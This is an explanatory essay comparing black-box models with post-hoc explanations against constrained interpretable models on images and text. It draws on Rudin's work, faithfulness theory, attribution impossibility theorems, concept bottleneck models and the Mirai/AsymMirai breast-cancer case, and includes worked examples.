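# Black-box models with faithful explanations versus constrained interpretable models on images and text

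## The question and the terms it turns on

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a machine-learning model does with its inputs. When a decision has serious consequences, some researchers want a model whose workings people can read, while others would accept an unreadable model with an explanation added afterwards. The choice is often easy for tables of data, because simple models frequently predict about as well as complicated ones. It is harder for images and text, where the strongest models are deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of learned arithmetic that nobody can follow by hand.

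Mirai, a real example from breast screening, is a deep network that uses a mammogram to estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, call it a black box that risks overreliance and wrong diagnoses. They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, which scores risk by how much the tissue differs between the two breasts. The study compared the models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, according to Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*. It used AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops cancer than to one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For cancer within one year, *AsymMirai* reports an AUC of 0.79 for the simpler model and 0.84 for Mirai; over five years, the figures are 0.66 and 0.71. Mirai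 therefore puts about five more of every 100 such pairs of patients in the right order. AsymMirai's three-year AUC rose to 0.92 among 183 patients for whom it kept highlighting the same tissue over time, but a hospital cannot know at a first visit who will belong to that group. A hospital choosing between the models has to decide whether ordering those five extra pairs correctly matters more than letting radiologists see which tissue raised the score.

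### Black boxes, constraints and explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any person to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. A model can fit one sense without the other. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is secret but would probably be readable if its owner published it, while a deep network is unreadable even when all its parameters are public. The dispute over images and text is about complexity, so the useful sense of *black-box model* is a model whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow.

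A *constrained interpretable model* has a restricted form, which lets people read part or all of its computation as the explanation. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the training problem like this:

minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f)

Here f is a candidate model, the zᵢ are the n training examples, and the loss measures error. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, and C sets how much error the designer will accept for a more readable model. The constraint rules out some forms of model altogether. On tabular data, the resulting model can be small enough for anyone to apply in their head. Rudin gives an example with three rules. It predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts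 no arrest for everybody else. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after training by a method that did not shape the model. The most common kind is an *attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and displays the results as a heat map, or saliency map. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says only that a house's price came from its roof and backyard. A better agent would show you comparable houses and how the roof and backyard affected the price.

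### Tables, pixels and words

Each column in a table already has a meaning, such as age or number of past strokes. Rudin and colleagues contrast tables with "raw" data such as images, sound and text, in which a single pixel or word is not useful on its own. Such data is more commonly called *unstructured*. A radiologist learns nothing from a brightness of 143 at row 212, column 87 of a mammogram, and that number changes if the patient stands a centimetre to the left, even though the breast is the same. Words are a less extreme case. "Malignant" in a pathology report means a good deal on its own, although "no malignant cells" reverses the meaning.

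Three rules about columns in a table are readable because the columns are, but Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable merely because it used only a few pixels. Something must first turn the pixels into more meaningful quantities. In current practice, a *backbone* does this. It is a pretrained network that converts an image or a text into a list of numbers for a later classifier.

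The simplest classifier to put on top is a *linear probe*. The researcher freezes the backbone, multiplies each number it produces by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe's accuracy is a fair baseline for an interpretable model to match, because it shows how well a plain classifier does with the same backbone. Researchers also use probes to find out what a network's numbers encode. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the developer Guide Labs about its own system, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model relies on it. For example, a probe might read a patient's age off the internal numbers of a cancer model, even though the model may ignore age when it computes the cancer score.

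### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what the model actually used to reach its output, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical text classifier that comes with a heat map of the words that supposedly mattered. The map marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the maps that look sensible, distrust the others, and do better at their task as a result, even though none of the maps shows what the classifier used.

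Neither users' approval nor their improved performance measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging faithfulness against human-written "correct" explanations, because these describe what a person thinks the model should have used, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. They worry most about a judge who sees a risk score with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and believes the explanation.

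An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second, simpler model that does use race could reproduce most of the original's predictions. If the second model were used as the explanation, a defendant would be told that the prediction was due to being black. That might be an accurate summary of the outputs, but it would misdescribe the computation, because the original model doesn't use race.

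Her example undercuts the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. This is one of three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests of faithfulness, though they don't claim that the assumptions are true. Tests that alter an input slightly and expect the explanation to stay much the same assume that a model reasons similarly when both its inputs and outputs are similar. Tests that delete the highlighted words assume that each word contributes independently of the rest, which the phrase "no malignant cells" already gives reason to doubt.

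Jacovi and Goldberg's main argument is that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. There are more computations than short descriptions, so by the pigeonhole principle the explanation must differ from the computation on some inputs. A critic who looks for such an input will therefore find one, whatever the method, and by 2020 many papers had done so. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want methods graded instead on how faithful they are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The same method might be good enough for film reviews and poor for question answering.

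I find no flaw in the pigeonhole step, but it proves only that failures exist.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because a method could fail on one scan in a million or on one in three. Measuring it also requires a unit, and Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs propose one for attributions. An attribution is faithful within a tolerance ξ if |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for every edit in a stated family, such as deleting a word, where Δ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ is the change the attribution predicted. If the attribution credits the word "no" with 2.0 points, deleting "no" should lower the score by 2.0, give or take ξ. They also require that the model has seen such edits in training, because a network that has never seen a missing word may respond to one erratically. Someone still has to choose ξ, which for a cancer score is a medical judgement.

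### The positions

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main camps as rival paradigms. Adherents of the *intrinsic* paradigm believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. Adherents of the *post-hoc* paradigm believe that black boxes can be explained, though perhaps only with great difficulty, and that they will be useful across more tasks.

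Rudin is the best-known advocate of the intrinsic side. For high-stakes decisions, she wants interpretable models wherever possible because they supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. She also argues that when the data allow many accurate models, one of them will often be interpretable. Her 2018 claim about images is more modest than her paper's title. She grants that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that some forms of it can be built into the model without losing accuracy. By 2021, Rudin and colleagues were making a stronger claim. They discuss a common example, the choice between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody understands and a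 less accurate human one. They reply that the choice is moot once someone builds an interpretable robot, and they see no reason to expect that robot to be worse. They exempt low-stakes uses such as advertising, and outputs that a person can check and correct, such as an outline of the heart's chambers.

Rudin also suggests that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, the hospital could keep using Mirai on the mammograms, because AsymMirai, which Rudin co-authored, has a lower AUC.

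The case for post-hoc explanation is partly practical. Companies usually take general-purpose models off the shelf and think about explanation later, and many lack the staff to build an interpretable model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that designers of interpretable models are always catching up with new black boxes, whereas a good post-hoc method would work on those too. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a philosophical argument. Scientists routinely learn from simplifications that are false in detail, and Oh argues that they can learn from approximate explanations in the same way, if they admit the approximation and test whatever it suggests. For example, an explanation that misdescribes the network may still point a biologist to the right gene, which laboratory experiments can then confirm. Oh limits the defence to scientific uses of models that researchers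 can inspect. It applies less well to one patient's five-year cancer risk score, because the explanation may not be tested until the patient develops cancer.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues think that neither the intrinsic nor the post-hoc approach has produced reliably faithful explanations. Their example of the intrinsic approach is attention, a mechanism in language models that computes a weight for each position in a text. Researchers read the weights as the importance of each word, but the weights apply to intermediate numbers, and earlier layers may already have mixed several words into each number. They object to the post-hoc approach because researchers have long proposed attribution methods that others then debunked, and because some probes do equally well on untrained networks. They would rather train models so that people can check the explanations, without restricting the architecture.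 One way is to train the model on partly deleted inputs, so that deleting words becomes a fair test of an explanation. Another is to optimise the model until a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. They also discuss models that explain themselves in words, but see little evidence so far that these explanations are faithful. They present these proposals as ideas with some early support.

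Some writers would emphasise validated performance instead. Oh summarises the philosopher Juan Durán's "computational reliabilism", the view that a reliable process can justify a belief even when nobody can trace its steps. The signs of reliability include the algorithm's technical robustness, expert assessment and acceptance across scientific communities. Oh also cites Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), who warn that post-hoc methods offer "false hope" in critical applications. On this view, the hospital should ask how accurate Mirai's scores are for new patients and worry less about how the model produces them.

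The other camps have replies to that. Validation figures themselves need scrutiny. Rudin and colleagues cite an AUC from fertility medicine that was too high because the test set included many obvious cases. Metrics also cover only what somebody thought to measure. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues mention a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer, but whose hiring system accepted only candidates with programming experience, a requirement that no standard fairness metric covers.

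### How much of an interpretable model is readable

A hospital choosing between Mirai and AsymMirai is choosing between a fully opaque model and a partly opaque one. Donnelly and colleagues built AsymMirai by keeping Mirai's deep-learning "front end" and replacing the rest, according to a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. The front end turns the pixels into numbers, and AsymMirai compares the left and right breasts using those numbers. A radiologist can see where the model found a difference, but not how the front end determines what counts as a difference.

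Most interpretable models for images and text are built this way. Rudin's own example for vision is a *prototype network*, which adds a special layer to the end of an ordinary deep network and classifies by comparing parts of an image with learned parts of training images. A *concept bottleneck model* scores named concepts, such as wing colour, and predicts the label from the scores. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) notes that the step from raw input to concepts may be complicated, and that researchers commonly use a small neural network even for the step from concepts to label, which is supposed to be readable. The paper replaces that small network with a decision tree that can pass difficult cases to a black box. On a standard set of bird photographs, the tree matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with 60,000 parameters in the step from concepts to label, and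 gave sufficient explanations for 57% of the data. The paper left the step from pixels to concepts unchanged. *MonoQPM* (2026) observes that inherently interpretable architectures frequently need post-hoc analysis too, which makes the distinction between the two camps less clear.

Text models follow the same pattern. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, has a concept module between its backbone and its output layer. The module holds 4% of the parameters, and Guide Labs says it does not claim that humans can understand the entire model.

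The constrained part of Steerling-8B still guarantees that the listed contributions are the ones the model added up, because the score for each possible output word is, by construction, a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. This doesn't guarantee that the concepts' names are accurate. The Guide Labs paper gives the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender, which makes the label misleading even though the sum is correct. *Leakage* is the term for information about the answer that reaches the prediction through concept scores but isn't part of what the concepts name. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs proof, and want explanations from such models to be put through the same tests as post-hoc ones.

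## Theoretical arguments about accuracy and about explanation

Rudin gives a mathematical reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields. She offers it as a plausible account rather than a theorem, and it is more convincing for tabular data than for images or text.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Many models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best, say one percentage point. Models in the set can disagree about individual cases while being about equally accurate overall. Rudin argues that if the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably contains some models that simpler models approximate well. Those simpler models would be nearly as accurate, so they would belong to the set too. An accurate interpretable model would therefore often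 exist, even if it were hard to find.

As evidence that the set is often large, she reports that very different algorithms tend to perform alike on the same data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She also reports that black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well in a 2018 credit-scoring competition, even though the organisers had asked for a black box with an explanation.

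The argument is weakest where it infers that a large and varied set of models contains a simple one. The set could hold a million different deep networks and no short rule. Rudin qualifies this inference with "probably", and whether it holds depends on the data. The argument also relies on the data being finite. More data rules out models that fit the first sample by luck, so the set may be smaller for a collection of millions of images than for a few thousand loan records.

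For images, a backbone must first turn the pixels into useful features, which a classifier then uses. The Rashomon argument may well apply to the classifier, so a simple one may be as accurate as a complicated one. But the argument gives no reason to think that the features themselves will be interpretable. Rudin's case in vision therefore rests on an example, the prototype network, which she reports is about as accurate as the network it was built from.

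### Two pixels

A two-pixel image shows why the features matter. Suppose each pixel, x₁ and x₂, is either black (0) or white (1), and the label is "same colour". Suppose also that the four possible images are equally common.

An additive model gives a separate score to each pixel, adds the scores, and answers "same" if the total exceeds a cut-off t. Let the first pixel score a₀ when black and a₁ when white, and let the second score b₀ or b₁. To classify every image correctly, the model needs

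a₀ + b₀ > t and a₁ + b₁ > t for the matching images, and

a₀ + b₁ ≤ t and a₁ + b₀ ≤ t for the others.

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the four scores sum to more than 2t, but adding the other two shows that they sum to at most 2t. Both can't be true, so the model gets at least one image wrong. It can get three right. For example, if it scores white as 1 and black as 0 and answers "same" only when the total exceeds 1.5, it is wrong only when both pixels are black.

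A network with two hidden units gets all four right. The units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is 1 − h₁ − h₂. If the pixels match, both units are zero and the output is 1. If they differ, one unit equals 1 and the output is 0.

The additive model has no feature that combines the two pixels, so it stays at 75% accuracy however much data it gets. This doesn't prove that the task needs a black box, since anyone can read this network, and "the pixels match" is an even shorter rule. A person can write a feature that combines two pixels by hand. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs, and the edge of a tumour involves far more than two pixels at a time, so in practice a backbone has to learn the features.

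According to *Disciplining Deliberation*, a 2024 paper on trade-offs in machine learning, accuracy and interpretability conflict when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and the accuracy lost is the "price" of interpretability. In the two-pixel task, this loss is 25 percentage points if only additive models count as interpretable, and zero if short logical rules also count. Any claim about the size of the loss therefore depends on which models one counts as interpretable.

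### The statistical cost of a constraint

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume only that somebody can sort a large class of models, H, into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. They don't define interpretability. The learner picks the model with the fewest training errors, either from all of H or from only the interpretable part, and they ask which choice makes fewer errors on new cases.

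Error on new cases has two parts. *Approximation error* is the error rate of the best model in the class. *Estimation error* is the extra error from choosing a different model because the training data are limited. Restricting the class can never reduce approximation error, because the best interpretable model was already in the full class H. It can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that fit the training data by luck.

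For example, suppose the restriction raises approximation error from 5% to 7% but lowers estimation error from 6% to 2%. The interpretable model then has a total error of 9%, compared with 11% for the unrestricted one. If the hospital collects so much data that both estimation errors almost vanish, the unrestricted model becomes more accurate, with an error of about 5% compared with 7%. Requiring interpretability can therefore raise or lower accuracy on the same task, depending on the amount of data.

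The amount of data needed to make estimation error small depends on the VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, estimation error is at most of the order of √((V + log(1/δ))/m), where m is the number of training examples. Additive models of the two-pixel image can label any three of the four images in every way, but not all four, so their VC dimension is 3. Once m is far larger than the VC dimension of the *unrestricted* class, a constraint can remove almost no estimation error, leaving only the approximation error it adds.

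These results assume that training cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, which fails when a hospital buys a different scanner. They also assume that the learner finds the model with the fewest training errors, and that the judgement of which models are interpretable does not depend on the training sample. Researchers could easily break this last assumption by training several prototype networks, looking at the training images each one uses as prototypes, and keeping the network whose prototypes look sensible.

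Dziugaite and colleagues add a point that weakens the statistical case for constraining models on images. When a class contains a model with almost no error, the bound on estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, a restricted class with C = 100 and 10,000 examples has a bound of 0.1. A class with four times the capacity that contains a nearly perfect model has a bound of 0.04, so the larger class could also have the lower estimation error. These bounds are upper limits, and real networks often do much better, so the theory describes what can happen but doesn't predict the size of the gap for a given set of scans.

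The same analysis applies to some black boxes. Dziugaite and colleagues allow "interpretable" to mean that a simple surrogate approximates the model well, or that people find the model's heat maps sensible. A hospital that accepts only black boxes with good explanations has therefore also restricted its choice of models, and may lose accuracy.

A constraint can make training harder even when it doesn't reduce accuracy in principle. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a formula with three alternatives that a doctor could easily read, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and fever) or (over 70 and unvaccinated)". No algorithm can efficiently learn accurate formulas of this form in every case unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. An efficient algorithm does exist if the learner may instead return a long list of "or" conditions that must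 all hold, provided that some three-part formula fits the data perfectly. But with 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are eight million possible conditions, and the resulting list may be unreadable.

Rudin agrees that such problems are hard in the worst case, but replies that particular ones can be manageable. Her group's software found the best list of rules for the rearrest data in under a minute. Those data were a table with a handful of meaningful columns, so the result is weak evidence that a search over image features would be manageable too.

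### Decision trees and neural networks

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, asks how well a network can imitate a decision tree. The usual worry is the reverse, that a readable tree can't match a network.

The trees in this paper compare one input at a time with a threshold, so the region where a tree outputs 1 is made of boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box. The networks have a single hidden layer of any width, with units that output zero up to a threshold and increase linearly above it. Kumar measures each function by its Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight such a network needs to represent it.

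With one input, this is roughly the total change in slope. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope of 10, so the slope changes by 10 at the bottom and 10 at the top, for a total of 20. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, the total is 200. For a sudden jump, it is infinite. Kumar proves that it is infinite for these trees with any number of inputs, as long as the "yes" region is bounded, so no network of this kind with limited weights can reproduce the tree's output exactly. Replacing each jump with a ramp or an S-shaped curve usually doesn't make the quantity finite once the tree splits on more than one input. Blurring the whole tree does, but Kumar's bound then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

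The obstacle disappears if the network only has to match the tree's final decisions. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite variation that reaches a fixed cut-off inside a box and nowhere else, so a network can reproduce the tree's decisions there without reproducing the jump in its output. The score is also close to the tree's output on average if few cases lie near the edge of the box.

None of this proves that trees lose accuracy on images, and the theorem doesn't cover deep networks. It still matters for explanation, because post-hoc methods usually explain a model's score. A network and a tree could classify every patient the same way while their scores rise and fall at different inputs. The network's gradient, the rate at which its score changes with each input, might then reveal nothing about the tree's thresholds.

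### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that an explanation that replicated all of that behaviour would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If people could also read the explanation, the original would already be interpretable. So if a model is too complicated to read, any readable copy must be wrong for some inputs.

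This follows from her definition. She then draws the stronger conclusion that users can't trust an explanation that is right 90% of the time, because they don't know which 10% are wrong. That conclusion depends on users not knowing where the errors occur, as well as on the error rate. If tests showed that all the errors came from scans with metal implants, a radiologist could rely on the explanations for other scans.

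An explanation can also answer a narrower question exactly, without copying the whole model. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the equipment used and not the patient's condition. If someone removed the word from one image and the score fell from 0.8 to 0.5, reporting that drop would be a true statement about what the network does with those two images, although nobody could replace the network with it. Rudin herself says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

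A narrow explanation may be true and still fail to answer the question that matters. One example is the counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt". Rudin objects that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help a judge or loan officer combine the score with facts outside the database. Heat maps have a similar limitation. Rudin shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Even if both correctly mark the pixels the network used, they don't explain why the network scored "husky" higher.

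Oh defends post-hoc explanations as useful simplifications and also replies to Rudin directly. Oh sees interpretable models and post-hoc explanations as philosophically alike because both are simplifications, the former of the world and the latter of a model.

Oh's main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in sections of human pancreas. The explanations drew attention to fat cells and to islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones such as insulin. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index, islets lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Because this finding depends on the measured distances, it would stand even if the explanations had misdescribed the networks.

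The analogy leaves out a second source of error, which is the explanation itself. Interpretable models and black boxes can both be wrong about a patient, but a black box's explanation can also be wrong about the black box, whereas an interpretable model's explanation accurately describes the part of the computation it covers. A patient who wants to contest a score needs to know about both errors. Oh also admits that the defence gives no measurable standard for how inaccurate an acceptable explanation can be.

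### No explanation is best everywhere

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) turn the idea that an explanation is right in some places and wrong in others into a theorem. They show that eight popular methods each fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour on a set of variations on the input, called a neighbourhood. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input. Integrated Gradients fades the input in from a blank one. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off in combinations, and Occlusion removes one at a time. The other three methods are Vanilla Gradients, Gradient × Input and C-LIME. Grad-CAM, a well-known heat-map method, and DeepLIFT don't fit this pattern.

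Suppose someone runs the two-pixel network on an image with both pixels black and explains its output with the formula 1 − x₁ − x₂. The formula gives 1 for the original image and 0 if only one pixel turns white, as the network does. If both turn white, however, the formula gives −1 and the network gives 1, so the explanation is off by 2.

The theorem generalises this. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the permitted kind can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. This follows from the definition of d, because every permitted formula has an error of at least d on some input, and so its largest error is at least d in any neighbourhood containing that input. For linear formulas and the two-pixel network, d is 0.5.

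The theorem supports Rudin's claim that a simple copy of a complicated model must fail somewhere, and it adds a minimum size for the failure. It doesn't apply when the model has the permitted form, because d is then zero. This can be true of the final layer of a concept bottleneck model, if that layer is a weighted sum of concept scores. The theorem does apply to a linear explanation of the same model in terms of pixels, because the layers between pixels and concepts are not linear.

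Han and colleagues conclude that people should specify the neighbourhood first, which then determines the best explanation. That explanation may still be poor. If the neighbourhood contains all four two-pixel images equally often, the linear formula with the smallest squared error is 0.5, with a weight of zero on each pixel. A user would conclude that neither pixel matters, even though the answer depends on both.

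### What the impossibility theorem proves

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two of the most widely used attribution methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models, neither can reliably show something as basic as what a model does when one feature changes slightly.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image. They call a method linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

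Suppose two models use a single feature, the brightness of a region in a scan, which is currently 0.6 and has a baseline of 0. Model A outputs 0.2 at the baseline and rises steadily, passing 0.7 at the current brightness. Model B also outputs 0.2 at the baseline, but it rises to 0.8 at a brightness of 0.5 and then falls, passing 0.7 at the current brightness. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for both models. Yet making the region slightly brighter raises A's output and lowers B's, so a user can't tell from the attribution which will happen.

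Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the current input, the class contains a model that has both. They then consider a user who must choose between two hypotheses, such as "brighter raises the score" and "brighter lowers it", from the attribution alone. For each hypothesis, they look at the user's lowest chance of being right across all the models for which it is true. These two chances add up to at most 1, the same total a coin flip gives.

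The proof assumes that the feature can vary within some range around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside that range, as an all-black baseline usually does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

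The result matters for real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero SHAP-type values as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival in the trial. An attribution of zero doesn't justify that conclusion. The model's output might rise and then fall back as the feature moves away from its baseline value, so the output can equal the baseline output even though the model is highly sensitive to the feature.

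Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite the theorem as a sign that faithful post-hoc importance scores may be impossible. But the theorem covers only complete and linear methods, a particular sort of question, and the worst case over all the functions a network could represent. Training might never produce the models that the proof relies on.

Bilodeau and colleagues address that last objection with a proof and an experiment. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable baseline. In the experiment, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved individual features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close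 to chance on images.

The image experiment is less damaging than it sounds because it treated single pixels as the features, and people reading a mammogram don't ask what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter. However, the theorem extends to groups of features, so it still applies when the features are regions of an image.

### What the theorems leave possible

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature fail even on very simple functions in which one group of features works together, whereas scores for whole groups can succeed. In the two-pixel network, for example, if the four images are equally common and both pixels are black, SHAP gives each pixel 0.25. But averaging over the colours of one pixel lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5, and then averaging over the other doesn't lower it further. A single score of 0.5 for the pair correctly measures the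 effect of removing both pixels, but doesn't measure the effect of removing either alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient correctly identifies whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. How far from the input the gradient remains informative depends on what else is known about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model could be any polynomial, knowing its gradient at one input rules out nothing about its values at a finite set of other inputs, because whatever values we choose for those inputs, some polynomial takes them and has that gradient. A local explanation does carry information if the gradient can only change at a limited rate β. For example, if the score is rising at a rate of 2 in some direction and β is 4, then after a distance of 0.5 it must have risen by at least 2 × 0.5 − ½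 × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5. Using this bound requires establishing β for the actual network, however, and networks made of linear pieces don't satisfy the condition because their gradients jump where the pieces meet.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. To find out whether a network uses the word "portable", a hospital could remove it from several hundred X-rays and compare the network's scores before and after. This gives an exact answer for the changes tried and needs no theory of attribution. Trying every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical, since 30 regions can be present or absent in over a billion ways. The hospital would also have to make sure that the edited X-rays still resembled those the network was trained on, because otherwise the scores may reveal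 little about how the network treats real patients' X-rays.

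## Accuracy comparisons on images

The theorems show that a constraint can reduce accuracy, but not by how much on real photographs. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measured an accuracy loss of 12 percentage points for a constrained model on photographs of scenes, while *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) measured a gain of 12 points for its constrained model on photographs of cars. Neither result generalises, because each depends on the form of the constraint, the backbone and the black box used for comparison.

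### Matching parts of training images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the prototype network that most later ones build on. It starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which passes small learned filters over a photograph. In the version that *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. The model calculates the squared distance d² from the prototype to every cell and keeps the closest match:

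similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), for the cell with the smallest d²

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a close match with d² = 0.1 has a similarity of 2.4, and a poor match with d² = 3 has one of 0.3. The score for each bird species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

*This looks like what?* (2025) describes training in three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes while the final weights stay fixed. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image, and the third adjusts only the final weights. The second stage lets the model show a user the training patch behind each similarity, but it can also reduce accuracy, since the nearest real patch may separate the species less well than the prototype did.

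### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes ĉ = g(x) and then ŷ = f(ĉ), where x is the image, ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the predicted label. The function f never receives the image itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this design on birds and on knee X-rays. One version trained both functions together by minimising

error on the label + λ · error on the concepts

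A small λ lets the model give up some accuracy on the concepts in exchange for better accuracy on the label. The paper uses λ = 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds, and reports competitive accuracy on both tasks.

The birds come from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that is still the main benchmark for these models. People labelled each photograph with 312 attributes. As *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains, researchers usually reduce these to 112 and give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if a label describes a wing that is hidden in a particular photograph.

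Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so most recent models use CLIP or something like it. CLIP is a network trained on captioned images that turns both images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and its caption. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the standard formulas. The score for concept k is I(x) · T(k), where I(x) is the list for the image and T(k) is the list for a phrase such as "orange beak". The score for a class is then

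Σₖ wₖ (I(x) · T(k))

with a learned weight wₖ for each concept.

This version can remove the bottleneck by accident. Multiplying the image's numbers by the concept lists and then by the weights is equivalent to multiplying them once by a combined set of weights, so the whole model is a linear probe. If there are fewer concepts than numbers in I(x), the model can't reproduce every possible linear probe, so the concepts do constrain it. But the CLIP backbone that Jiang and colleagues use produces 512 numbers. With 512 phrases whose lists are linearly independent, the model can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the phrases mean. Jiang and colleagues found strong accuracy with 512 random words, and Tapli and colleagues got over 85% on 100 object categories with random strings of letters. A linear concept model may therefore match a linear probe's accuracy because the two are equivalent.

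### Adding up patches or pixels

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, so that it looks at a photograph only through small patches. They called the result a BagNet. Its score for class k is the average evidence from the P patches:

scoreₖ = (1/P) Σₚ eₖ(p)

If the evidence for "cardinal" in four patches is 6, 2, 1 and −1, the score is their average, 2. A heat map of the evidence therefore shows the values the model uses to calculate the score, although a deep network still computes the evidence from each patch.

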